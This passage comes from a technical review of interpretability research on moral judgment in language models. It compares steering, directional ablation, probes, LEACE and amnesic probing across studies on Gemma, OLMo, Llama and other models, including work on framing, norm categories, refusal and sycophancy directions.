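| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the answer direction reduces the shift no more than removing a random set does, while the framing directions account for most of the shift. By layer 28, the answer and framing directions overlap heavily. The later layers therefore seem to move framing information from directions almost perpendicular to the answer direction into the answer direction. Much of this transfer happens in ten attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier tokens), mostly in layers 23 and 24. Replacing their outputs with averages cut the shift from 12.2 to 5.0 logits, whereas doing the same to ten random heads left it unchanged. Konrad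 and colleagues appear to have chosen both the directions and the heads on the same dilemmas they used to test them, which probably inflates the percentages somewhat.

These results suggest a different interpretation of the related study *Shingeki no Features*, where steering along the mean framing direction recovered under 5% of the judgment gap. *Shingeki no Features* used 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas and Gemma 3 4B, presumably the tuned version, since it found a 20-logit gap opening at layer 23. In this model, the verdict clearly depends on the framing. Steering therefore seems more likely to have failed because a single direction captures too little of the framing information, or because it was applied in the wrong place, than because the model doesn't use that information. Konrad and colleagues don't report steering along the mean difference or removing it alone, which would help decide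 between these explanations.

### What the pretrained result rests on

Covariance correction cannot explain the null result in the pretrained model, because the framing direction is already a mean difference and the shift of 0.04 logits comes from replacing the text, which doesn't involve an extracted direction.

Konrad and colleagues conclude that framing has no causal effect on the pretrained model's judgment, but they report patching, head removal and subspace removal only for the tuned model. For the pretrained model they report verdict shifts, probes, cosines and the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state into word scores as if that layer were the last. Patching would have told them little about the pretrained model, because few of its dilemmas could have met the 2-logit requirement. Steering along the framing directions was possible and would have tested the claim more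 directly. Their causal evidence is that changing the text does not consistently change the balance between "Yes" and "No".

The low cosines add little to this. In the last layer, the verdict score is, apart from a rescaling step, the dot product of the hidden state with the answer direction, so a near-zero shift almost guarantees a near-zero cosine. In earlier layers, the cosine is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information. The tuned model's cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, yet its state at layer 20 carries more than half of the verdict gap. The relevant quantity in those layers is the readout gradient, which accounts for the remaining layers and can be far from the answer direction.

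A bigger problem is that the pretrained model's "Yes" or "No" may not be a verdict. The model has not been trained to answer questions, so after a story and a question it might continue the story, or favour "Yes" or "No" according to how often each follows such questions in general. This could be ruled out if the model's score separated obviously good from obviously bad conduct in the same format, but Konrad and colleagues report no such check.

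A loading error would also produce this pattern. Konrad and colleagues warn that a common way of loading Gemma-3 silently gives the model random output weights, which makes the cosines look like noise at every layer. They used their own loader to avoid this, and the tuned model's results suggest that it works. But they still found noise-level cosines at every layer in the pretrained model, so evidence that this checkpoint predicts ordinary text well would make the null result more convincing.

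### What instruction tuning changes

Other pretrained models do produce moral verdicts with a suitable prompt. Liga and colleagues gave seven pretrained models and their tuned versions phrases to complete as plain text. When the prompt was only a phrase such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" followed by "is", the models favored positive words more strongly for the morally better phrase in a pair in a median of 97% of cases. All 14 models also tended to score acceptable scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark above unacceptable ones, with the lowest AUROC at 0.73.

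Tuning did not create this preference. Liga and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributes to the moral answer by copying its output from one version of a pair to the other. Each pretrained model's pattern of contributions correlated with its tuned version's at 0.87 to 0.97. In four of the smaller models, the total size of the effects was 13% to 48% lower after tuning. If tuning generally connected unused moral information to the verdict, one would expect the effects to grow.

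The two studies are compatible if the pretrained Gemma-3-4B can't reliably answer in a Yes-or-No format, or if its judgments of acts don't depend on how the story is told. It would help to distinguish these possibilities if the model completed a sentence such as "What they did was morally" after each story, and a range of approving and disapproving words were scored.

Studies of the geometry of moral representations also suggest that most of the structure is in place before tuning. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed a three-dimensional moral subspace through the training of OLMo-3. The subspace had a stable orientation by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, turned it by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not turn it further. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks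 Internally?* reports that a subspace representing endorsement is likewise recoverable in pretrained models and changes mainly during supervised fine-tuning. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) finds similar layer-by-layer patterns in pretrained, tuned and safeguard versions of the same models.

A 40-degree turn is large enough to affect steering. If a researcher pushes the tuned model along a direction taken from the pretrained one, about three quarters of the push's length lies along the new direction. But none of these three results shows whether the verdict starts to depend on moral information during tuning, so the claim that tuning creates the dependence still rests mainly on one pair of Gemma checkpoints.

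### Identifying the kind of norm

Liga and colleagues give a better-controlled example of information that a model represents but hardly uses in its verdicts. They tested whether a model represents which kind of norm a phrase involves, and whether that representation affects its verdict. Their 227 minimal pairs consist of 80 moral ones, 107 about other norms (prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence) and 40 descriptive ones, in which nobody's conduct is judged.

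The models represent which of the five standards a phrase concerns. Liga and colleagues had each model complete "[phrase] is a matter of" after five example sentences, and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the next word from a middle layer by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. At the best layer, the lens probability of moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99.

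This information also captures more than the topic. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 twin pairs that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. A classifier trained only on the main pairs identified the moral member of 90% of the twin pairs.

They then tested how the lens's direction for moral words affects verdicts by removing it or replacing it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and for the other pairs by less or not at all. The direction comes from the category words, not the test pairs, so the drop cannot result from selecting the direction on those pairs.

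Removing moral information located in other ways had similarly small effects. One method used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions called features. Without "morally" in the prompt, removing the features that distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms reduced the moral preference by 5% to 10% in four of ten cases. Disabling the 25 neurons per layer that best make this distinction reduced the preference by 5% to 9% in four Llama models, again only without "morally" in the prompt. In both tests, Liga and colleagues chose the components on half of the pairs and measured the effect on the other half. Each removal may have left copies of the information elsewhere in the model, so the percentages are not upper limits, but if the true effect were large, three unrelated methods would all have had to miss it.

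As a control, Liga and colleagues also steered along the mean difference from phrases about other norms to moral phrases. This made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral when the prompt asked what kind of matter it was. When the prompt asked for an evaluation, the same steering lowered every kind of judgment, not just moral ones. The lack of a specifically moral effect on the verdict is therefore not simply because the direction is too poor to affect the model.

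Unsurprisingly, a verdict depends little on whether the matter is a moral one. Someone can tell that comforting a child is better than mocking one without first deciding whether this is a question of morality or manners. But many moral probes are trained to separate moral from non-moral text, so their directions encode that distinction, and even a perfect direction for it would be a poor way to make a model more approving. A direction meant to steer verdicts should come from examples that differ in acceptability.

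The category has some bearing on the answers. The preference for the better version was reliably stronger for cases like the seatbelt one involving the child than for their self-regarding twins in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and reliably weaker in none. The components that Liga and colleagues removed account for little of that difference.

### A direction shared with manners and prudence

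Directions built from acceptability do move verdicts, even when they are computed from non-moral examples. Liga and colleagues took pairs of phrases about non-moral norms and computed a stance direction, the mean difference between the better and worse versions. They derived it from half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, adding it at three quarters of each model's depth. In all 14 models, it raised the evaluation of moral, other-norm and descriptive phrases by 40% to 240% of the gap between the two versions of a pair. Its cosine similarity with the direction computed from moral pairs was 0.72 to 0.94.

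The attention heads that most affect the verdict are also not specific to moral judgments. Liga and colleagues first selected, in each model, the ten heads whose effects differed most between moral and neutral prompts. On the new pairs, when the prompt contained "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, their share was slightly smaller for moral judgments (0.90). Replacing the heads' outputs with averages removed about a fifth of the preference in both kinds of pair, or somewhat more for other norms. On ETHICS scenarios, which other researchers wrote, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

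A linear classifier could identify the kind of norm from the output of these heads with a median accuracy of 83%, but it did equally well on ten random heads. The output of the heads that produce the verdict therefore contains information about the kind of norm, but this information does not change how much those heads contribute to the verdict.

The shared variable may be even broader than the judgment of conduct. Some phrases, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair", describe something good or bad that happens to a person and is nobody's fault. For these phrases, the same heads carried the same share as for norms when the prompt did not contain "morally".

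The experiments may only have found machinery for producing positive words. The score counts words like "good" and "wrong", and the stance push raises it for both the better and the worse version of a pair. To test this for the heads, Liga and colleagues had the model choose between the two versions, labeled A and B, so that the answer contained no evaluative word. Removing the heads reduced the moral preference by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads, but the reduction was larger than for every random set in only six of the 14 models. The heads appear to contribute to more than word choice in some models, and the evidence is unclear in the others. Liga and colleagues did not report results for the stance direction on this task.

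The tuned Gemma gives some evidence for a more specifically moral route. Konrad and colleagues found that the framing direction for their dilemmas aligned with several evaluative word pairs, including true/false and good/bad, but not with neutral pairs such as cat/dog. The mean difference between positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather had a cosine of 0.02 with the answer direction at layer 25, compared with 0.31 for the moral framing. This is a weak test of moral specificity because it measures alignment rather than the effect of an intervention, and because descriptions of food and weather differ from the dilemmas in many other ways. Pairs about etiquette would be a closer control, and Liga and colleagues found that those share the route.

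### Refusal and moral judgment

Whether a model uses a piece of moral information also depends on the output. In the study that tracked OLMo-3's training, Reblitz-Richardson also compared moral judgment with refusal (declining a request). The experiment copied moral information between the requests in 42 matched pairs and measured how much the model's moral judgments and refusals each changed in response.

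As more of the moral subspace was copied, the effect on judgment grew to 66% of the full effect. The effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect, roughly what a single direction for harmfulness could account for. Most of what determined refusal lay outside the moral subspace. The model therefore has moral information that affects how it evaluates conduct but largely does not affect whether it helps.

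The difference between judgment and refusal is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Reblitz-Richardson's main test of it includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The test also measured movement along internal directions associated with the two decisions, not changes in the model's replies. The pattern did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal responded to the moral subspace about as strongly as judgment did (0.85 and 0.79 of the full effect, respectively), and the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

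The result makes it risky to conclude from only one kind of answer that a model does not use a moral direction. A direction that does not affect refusals may still change verdicts, and a framing that does not change a pretrained model's "Yes" or "No" answers may still affect its other continuations.

### Probes that succeed on vocabulary

An accurate moral probe may also just detect words, as in the wallet stories, where the verb reveals the label. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a probe's accuracy vocabulary could explain in OLMo-2 1B, a small pretrained model. The standard dataset has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe reached 96% accuracy on these pairs. A classifier given only which words each sentence contained, and nothing from the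 language model, reached 86%.

The probe used hidden states averaged over the whole sentence, so the state at "betrayed" contributes directly to the average. The pairs contrast moral with neutral content, not right with wrong. Steering along the resulting direction might therefore raise the probe's score for moral content without moving the model's verdict toward approval or disapproval.

Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 compositional pairs in which the action stays the same and the changed words are mild on their own, so single words reveal much less. In one pair, a woman lied to her parents "to protect her younger brother" or "to humiliate" him. In another, a judge accepted a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The word-only classifier reached 63% accuracy. The probe averaged 77% across layers after the early part of pretraining and reached 86% at the best layer of the finished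 model.

A probe could still learn that "humiliate" goes with the immoral label, so a low score for single words does not show that the model combines them. The pairs therefore come in four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its changed words with the others. The probe was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier. OLMo-2 1B therefore represents moral differences that depend on context, even though vocabulary explains much of the standard probe's success.

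The study tests how well probes can read the hidden states but includes no controlled steering of moral answers, so it does not establish whether the model uses this contextual information in a verdict. The compositional pairs would suit a steering test because a direction derived from them is less likely to encode a list of loaded words.

The same problem affects directions that researchers find without training a probe. Liga and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond more to moral than to neutral prompts. In all 14 of their autoencoders, the features they found responded mostly to the word at the end of the prompt. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words like "typically". In one model, 91 such features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers exchanged the endings, activation rose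 to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the moral ones. Removing the features changed moral and non-moral preferences alike.

### Comparing the explanations

An accurate moral direction that fails to steer could be detecting vocabulary, or it could encode moral information that the later layers don't use for this answer. It could also capture only a small part of a broader evaluative variable that drives the verdict. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart because their predictions differ.

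If the direction detects vocabulary, its accuracy should drop when both classes contain similar words or when the test examples use new ones. This explanation fits the 91 autoencoder features well and the standard probe in part. It does not explain the null result in the pretrained Gemma, where replacing the entire text left the answer unchanged. It also does not explain how the classifier recognised the moral text in a pair when almost all the words were the same.

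If the later layers don't use the information, changing it in the text should have little effect on the verdict, even though the same direction may alter a different answer. The category of norm comes closest to passing both tests. It has little effect on the verdict through any of the recipes tried, and a direction for it changes how the model labels the matter. The pretrained Gemma passes the first test, but no experiment has shown that its framing directions affect any other output, so it is a weaker example than the title *Decoded but Unused* suggests.

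If the verdict depends on a broad evaluative variable, a direction derived from non-moral examples should shift moral verdicts, and removing what is distinctively moral should have little effect. Liga and colleagues found both results with short phrases. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a related pattern across six moral systems and 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own direction within a shared endorsement subspace, but the directions are largely interchangeable when researchers intervene with them. The near-identical effects of Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors are also consistent with a broad evaluative variable.

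It is still unclear how broad the variable is. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier study of moral foundations found a component that the foundations share and that differs from a set of non-moral concepts, but could not determine whether it represents morality or the emotional charge that moral statements share with other text. The model may need only a general sense of good and bad to judge short phrases. It needs more to judge a dilemma in which a kind act breaks a serious promise, but the phrases in these experiments contain few such conflicts. Finer moral distinctions may also be hard to read from a model's hidden states. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* used linear probes to predict detailed human ratings on ten moral dimensions, and the best model's hidden states explained at most 26% of the variation.

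## Removing a direction to test whether the verdict needs it

Steering can show that pushing along a direction is enough to change a verdict. Removing the direction instead tests whether the model can still reach its usual verdict without the information in that direction. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, partly because of how the researcher computed it.

### Why removal and steering can disagree

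For small changes, the readout gradient $g$ determines the result of both tests. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along a unit direction $\hat v$ changes the verdict score by $\alpha\, g^\top\hat v$. Removing the component along $\hat v$ changes it by

$$-(\hat v^\top h)\,(g^\top \hat v)$$

The slope $g^\top\hat v$ is the same for steering and removal, but the experimenter chooses the steering strength $\alpha$, while the hidden state fixes the amount removed, $\hat v^\top h$. Suppose the verdict score rises by 3 for each unit along $\hat v$, but $\hat v^\top h$ always stays between -0.01 and 0.01. Steering with strength 2 raises the score by 6, whereas removal changes it by at most 0.03. The direction therefore steers the model well even though the model doesn't use it to tell one act from another.

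The same reasoning applies to the gap in verdicts between acceptable and unacceptable acts. If $m$ is the difference between the two classes' mean activations, the gap is $g^\top m$, and removing $\hat v$ reduces it by $(g^\top\hat v)(\hat v^\top m)$. Steering works if the direction affects the verdict, but removal works only if the classes also differ along that direction.

This can reverse the ranking of two recipes. In the earlier example with one moral and one nuisance coordinate, $m$ was $(1,0)$ and the classifier direction was $(0.22,-0.98)$. Under the gradient $(1,-1)$, the classifier direction steered slightly better than $m$, but removing it closes only 26% of the verdict gap, while removing $m$ closes all of it. Removing the classifier direction closes 5% of the gap under the gradient $(1,0)$ and widens it by 16% under $(1,1)$.

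Removing a direction can also fail to reveal a variable that the verdict needs if the model stores that variable redundantly or later layers rebuild it. As an example of redundancy, suppose the verdict score is the larger of two components, which are both 3 for the returned wallet and both 0 for the kept one. Adding 3 to either component of the kept wallet gives it the returned wallet's score, but removing either component alone changes neither wallet's score.

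### Amnesic probing

The removal test for probes goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse.

They removed each property in rounds. In each round, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states, then projected the classifier's directions out of those states. They stopped when a classifier trained on what remained did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

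Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large removal can damage a model. The second gives the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the layers after the removal. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal also took away something other than the property.

The table shows their results for words that BERT could see in its input, which it predicted with 94% accuracy before any removal.

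| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 90% | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| Named entity | 133 | 94% | 93% | 83% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

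The clearest contrast is between coarse part of speech and phrase boundaries. Probes detect both accurately, but removing part of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while removing either phrase boundary raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish this.

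The phrase-boundary result also depends on the task. When the word was hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing the directions that encode phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for random directions. For phrase ends, the drop was 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. These effects are small, but a null result for one kind of output may not carry over to another. A moral direction could be unnecessary for a "Yes" or "No" and still matter when the model explains its answer.

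### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Removing the two phrase boundaries took 22 and 36 directions, although each is a yes-or-no property. One reason is that removing a classifier direction can leave most of the difference between the class means in place. In the two-dimensional example, removing the best classifier direction lowers the best achievable AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.75.

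*LEACE* (2023) replaces this repeated search with a formula. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. One direction of the proof uses the same convexity argument that Belrose uses for the mean difference.

An ordinary projection therefore meets the condition if it removes $m$. Removing a logistic direction meets it only if that direction is parallel to $m$. Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

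$$h' = h - m\,\frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top m}, \qquad w = S^{-1}m$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average hidden state. LEACE uses both of the directions that this comparison has set against each other. It measures the class signal along the best classifier $w$ and subtracts it along the mean difference $m$.

In the example, LEACE keeps the part of the moral coordinate that the nuisance coordinate predicts and removes the rest. This erases the average difference between the classes, as does setting the moral coordinate to its average in every story. With equal class sizes, the mean squared change is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.25 for the other edit.

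The guarantee applies only to averages over the distribution that supplied $m$, so an estimate from a few dozen examples may leave some of the difference between class means in new examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose every positive example scores 0, while negative examples score −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

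Later layers are also nonlinear, so they may use differences that no linear classifier can detect, or rebuild the ones that LEACE removed. *LEACE* addresses rebuilding with concept scrubbing, which applies the formula at each layer in turn. Scrubbing removes only linear information, but a null result after it would be stronger evidence than one after removing a single direction at a single layer.

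### Refusal and sycophancy

In 2026 an independent researcher compared removing logistic and mean-difference directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results are preliminary because they appeared in a forum post without peer review. The table also includes the cosine between the mean difference and a version of it with the direction of greatest within-class variation projected out.

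| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic direction | Cosine, plain and adjusted mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced the behaviour | Reduced the behaviour | at least 0.92 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced the behaviour | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced the behaviour | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints | 0.12 |

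Neither recipe was reliably better. The sycophancy result matches the usual account, in which a probe points away from the variable that the model uses. The Gemma-2 result is the opposite. The adjusted mean difference reduced refusals by 17 points, while the plain version produced a 3-point rise. The post gives no interval for that rise, so it might be a null result rather than a true reversal.

The researcher claims that every direction could detect its behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and could also steer it. The post's table contradicts the first claim, since the Mistral mean difference has an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance. That direction's failure is therefore not evidence about accurate directions that the model does not use. The post also describes four model families, but the table covers only three.

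The proposed explanation for Gemma-2 is a confound, a feature that differs systematically between the classes without being the concept of interest. Suppose 80% of the acceptable wallet stories are formal, compared with 20% of the unacceptable ones, and formality shifts the hidden state by a vector $f$. The mean difference is then

$$m = m_{\text{moral}} + (0.8-0.2)\,f$$

If $f$ is perpendicular to the moral shift and five times as long, $m$ is $(1,3)$, where the first coordinate is moral and the second is formality. Removing $m$ from a state $(x,y)$ leaves a moral component of $0.9x - 0.3y$, which is nine tenths of the original moral component minus three tenths of the formality component. For an informal story at $(1,-1)$, the moral component rises from 1 to 1.2, so removal can push the verdict the wrong way. A strong enough push along $m$ would still steer the verdict, because $m$ has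 some moral component.

Here the covariance correction helps. Because formality also varies within each class, a classifier gives it less weight. If the other noise has variance 1 in both coordinates, the classifier direction is proportional to $(1, 0.6)$. This direction is 31 degrees from the moral axis, compared with 72 for $m$. Removing the classifier direction leaves only 26% of $x$ in the moral component. In the earlier example, the correction turned the classifier away from the moral coordinate, but the classes there did not differ in the nuisance on average.

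The post recommends the plain mean difference if its cosine with the adjusted version is at least 0.80, and the adjusted version otherwise. Some direction worked in 17 of 22 cases, and this rule identified all 17, but the researcher chose the threshold on the same data. The rule also assumes that the greatest variation within a class is a confound. In the earlier example, the direction of greatest variation lies only 10 degrees from $m$, so the adjustment removes almost all of the moral component. The cosine drops to 0.18 and the rule selects the adjusted direction, even though removing that direction would close only 3% of the gap under the gradient $(1,0)$. The same could happen with moral data, where acts within a class may vary most in how good or bad they are.

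### What null and positive results permit

If removing a direction changes the verdict more than removing the same number of random directions does, then the verdict depends on something along that direction, at least on the prompts tested. This comparison can still mislead because ordinary ablation sets the component to zero. If the average hidden state extends 10 units along the direction, removal shifts every state by about 10 units, whereas random directions usually overlap much less with the average state and cause a smaller shift. Setting the component to its average value instead avoids this problem.

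Removing a direction also removes whatever correlates with it in the data, so a change in the verdict does not show that the verdict depended on moral information. A researcher can test for a suspected confound by removing a direction for it, or by checking whether judgments about unrelated matters change as much.

A null result supports only the claim that the verdict does not need the component removed at that layer. To conclude that the verdict doesn't need the moral distinction at all, a researcher has to show that newly trained probes cannot recover the distinction right after the removal or in later layers, and the confidence interval has to exclude effects large enough to matter. Even then, the model may use a nonlinear form of the distinction. If the direction is mostly confound, as in the formality example, a null result is almost no evidence about whether the verdict needs the moral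 distinction, because most of the moral component is still there.

### Removing moral directions

Liga and colleagues removed the category direction with little effect on verdicts, but that direction does not separate right from wrong. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) removed a direction that separates good acts from bad ones. They computed it by subtracting the average last-token hidden state for 48 descriptions of bad acts from the average for 48 descriptions of good acts. They did not test a logistic probe direction.

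Their main question was whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of value. Qwen2.5-7B rated sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an ungrammatical one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

Single ablation did not reliably change the models' moral ratings. Cho and colleagues therefore used what they call double ablation, which subtracts the component twice:

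$$h' = h - 2(\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

Double ablation reverses the component along the direction instead of deleting it. A state at 4 moves to −4, so the intervention adds an opposite signal that varies with the story. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, double ablation lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. This is evidence that reversing the component affects the ratings, but not that the model needs the component to produce them.

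The null result from single ablation is also weak evidence, because a correlation doesn't change if all ratings shrink by the same proportion. Suppose the direction carries 30% of the part of the ratings that tracks human judgment, and the noise stays the same. Single ablation would then lower the correlation from 0.92 to about 0.85, and double ablation would lower it to about 0.68. The smaller drop could easily go undetected in this study's sample of 34 items. If the ratings depended entirely on this direction, however, reversing its contribution would have made the correlation negative. Most of the moral information in the ratings therefore seems to come from other directions or tokens, or from later layers that restore it.

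The effect was at least partly selective. Double ablation of the moral direction did not consistently change ratings of animal size, state temperature or how wet different kinds of weather are. It improved grammar ratings in the middle layers and raised the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. General damage to the model would be unlikely to improve other judgments. But Cho and colleagues describe no random-direction control, and the 0.55 comes from the layer with the largest gain.

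Reblitz-Richardson used single ablation in the study of six moral foundations, as a preliminary check on OLMo-2 7B. The check measured how the model continued 48 prompts, not whether it approved of an act. Specificity compared how much removing a foundation's direction affected continuations about that foundation with how much it affected continuations about the others. Negative values meant greater harm to continuations about the foundation whose direction was removed. Specificity went from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14.

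Comparing the six foundations helps to rule out general damage to the model, which should affect them all alike. But without removing random directions as a control, the comparison can't show how large a gap between foundations would arise by chance. The directions came from contrasts between moral and neutral sentences, so removing one may simply make words typical of that foundation less likely.

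Steering produced much larger effects, with specificity rising from 0.08 at strength 1 to 3.59 at strength 20. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the strongest steering took the hidden states outside their normal range. Removal can take away only what the hidden state already contains, so an experimenter can't keep increasing it as they can with steering.

It is also unclear whether the ablation removed the probe weights or the mean difference. The description refers to the directions used throughout the study, which are probe weights, but the name of the results file contains "mean_diff". The distinction could matter because the two directions may differ considerably. Reblitz-Richardson does report the cosine between them for each foundation in the smaller OLMo-2 1B. It is between 0.67 and 0.72, close to the earlier estimate, which means an angle of 44 to 48 degrees. At that angle, an ordinary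 projection that removes the probe direction would leave about 70% of the length of the mean difference.

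## Finding directions by their effect on the output

Logistic regression and the mean difference find a direction from hidden states and labels without using the model's verdict, so the experimenter learns only afterwards whether the direction steers. Other methods use the model's output during the search. A researcher can compute many candidate directions and keep the one that steers best on held-out examples, train the intervention by gradient descent, or run distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a hidden state to exchange between prompts. These methods are more likely to find an intervention that changes the verdict, but it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

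### Choosing a candidate by its steering effect

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, tested whether a person's past conduct changes a model's later choice on that person's behalf. In one prompt, the model acts as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The prompt first describes an earlier, unrelated act by Alex that was good, neutral or bad. The study measures the probability of the most moral option. Each prompt appears in three versions that rotate the answer labels, so a push toward one label can't raise the average probability.

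La Cava and Tagarelli computed candidate directions as mean differences between prompts with a good history and prompts with a neutral one. They did this at every layer but the last and at two tokens, the end of the history and the end of the prompt, which gives 62 candidates in a 32-layer model. They used 180 combinations of histories and decisions to compute the directions, 60 to choose among them and 120 for the final test. A candidate had to raise the moral choice when added and lower it when subtracted. They compared the candidates that did so on three criteria: control in both directions, orderly movement across the three options, and a smaller effect from histories that were favourable but not moral. They kept the candidate whose weakest result on these criteria was the best.

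In seven of the eight models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters, the chosen layer was not the one with the highest AUROC at the same token. La Cava and Tagarelli take this as a sign that moral history is easiest to read and easiest to steer at different layers. The count is weak evidence for that, because two noisy curves over dozens of layers would rarely peak at the same layer even if they had the same underlying shape.

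The steering worked fairly well. La Cava and Tagarelli scaled the direction to a tenth of the length of a typical hidden state and added or subtracted it at every token of prompts with a neutral history. Adding it raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. The shifts were statistically significant in 14 of 16 combinations of model and sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, the odds changed 11- to 12-fold while the probability moved by less than 3 points, which can happen when a model is already almost certain of its choice.

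A direction from favourable but non-moral histories had a smaller effect in 14 of the 16 combinations. This comparison somewhat favours the moral direction, because La Cava and Tagarelli chose the layer and token for that direction, partly by a similar criterion. On 200 items from another dataset, Moral Stories, the moral direction also moved probabilities the right way under both signs in five of the eight models.

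Every candidate direction here was a difference of means, so the search compared locations in the model but not methods for computing a direction. Adding directions from logistic regression to the same pool would allow a comparison of the two methods on a moral choice.

### Training an intervention

Instead of choosing from a pool, a researcher can search all unit vectors for the one that raises the verdict score most on a set of training prompts:

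$$\hat v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(h_i + \alpha v)$$

For a small push of fixed size, the direction that raises the verdict score most on average is the average readout gradient, scaled to length one. In the earlier two-dimensional example with the gradient $(1,-1)$, this direction is $(0.71,-0.71)$. A unit push along it raises the verdict score by 1.41, compared with 1 for the mean difference and 1.19 for the classifier direction.

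Searching for a direction by its effect on the output requires no moral labels, so the search can return a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Training therefore needs extra conditions, such as requiring the direction to have the opposite effect on reversed questions or no effect on unrelated ones.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an honesty intervention of this general type. It adjusts the model's weights rather than a single hidden state, and the user sets it to $+1$ or $-1$. The training data were 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. The main training objective rewards the two settings for changing the difference between the paired prompts' hidden states in opposite directions. Two penalties apply to the output. One limits how far next-word probabilities may move, and the other requires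 the two settings to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions.

Clark then tested Gemma-3-1B on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with Yes-or-No answers. In many of them, honesty conflicts with another value, such as loyalty or self-interest. The control questions were about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, for example a favourite colour.

| Method | Honesty answers that flipped | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers that flipped |
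|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompt to be honest or dishonest | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Vector from a mean difference or principal component | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

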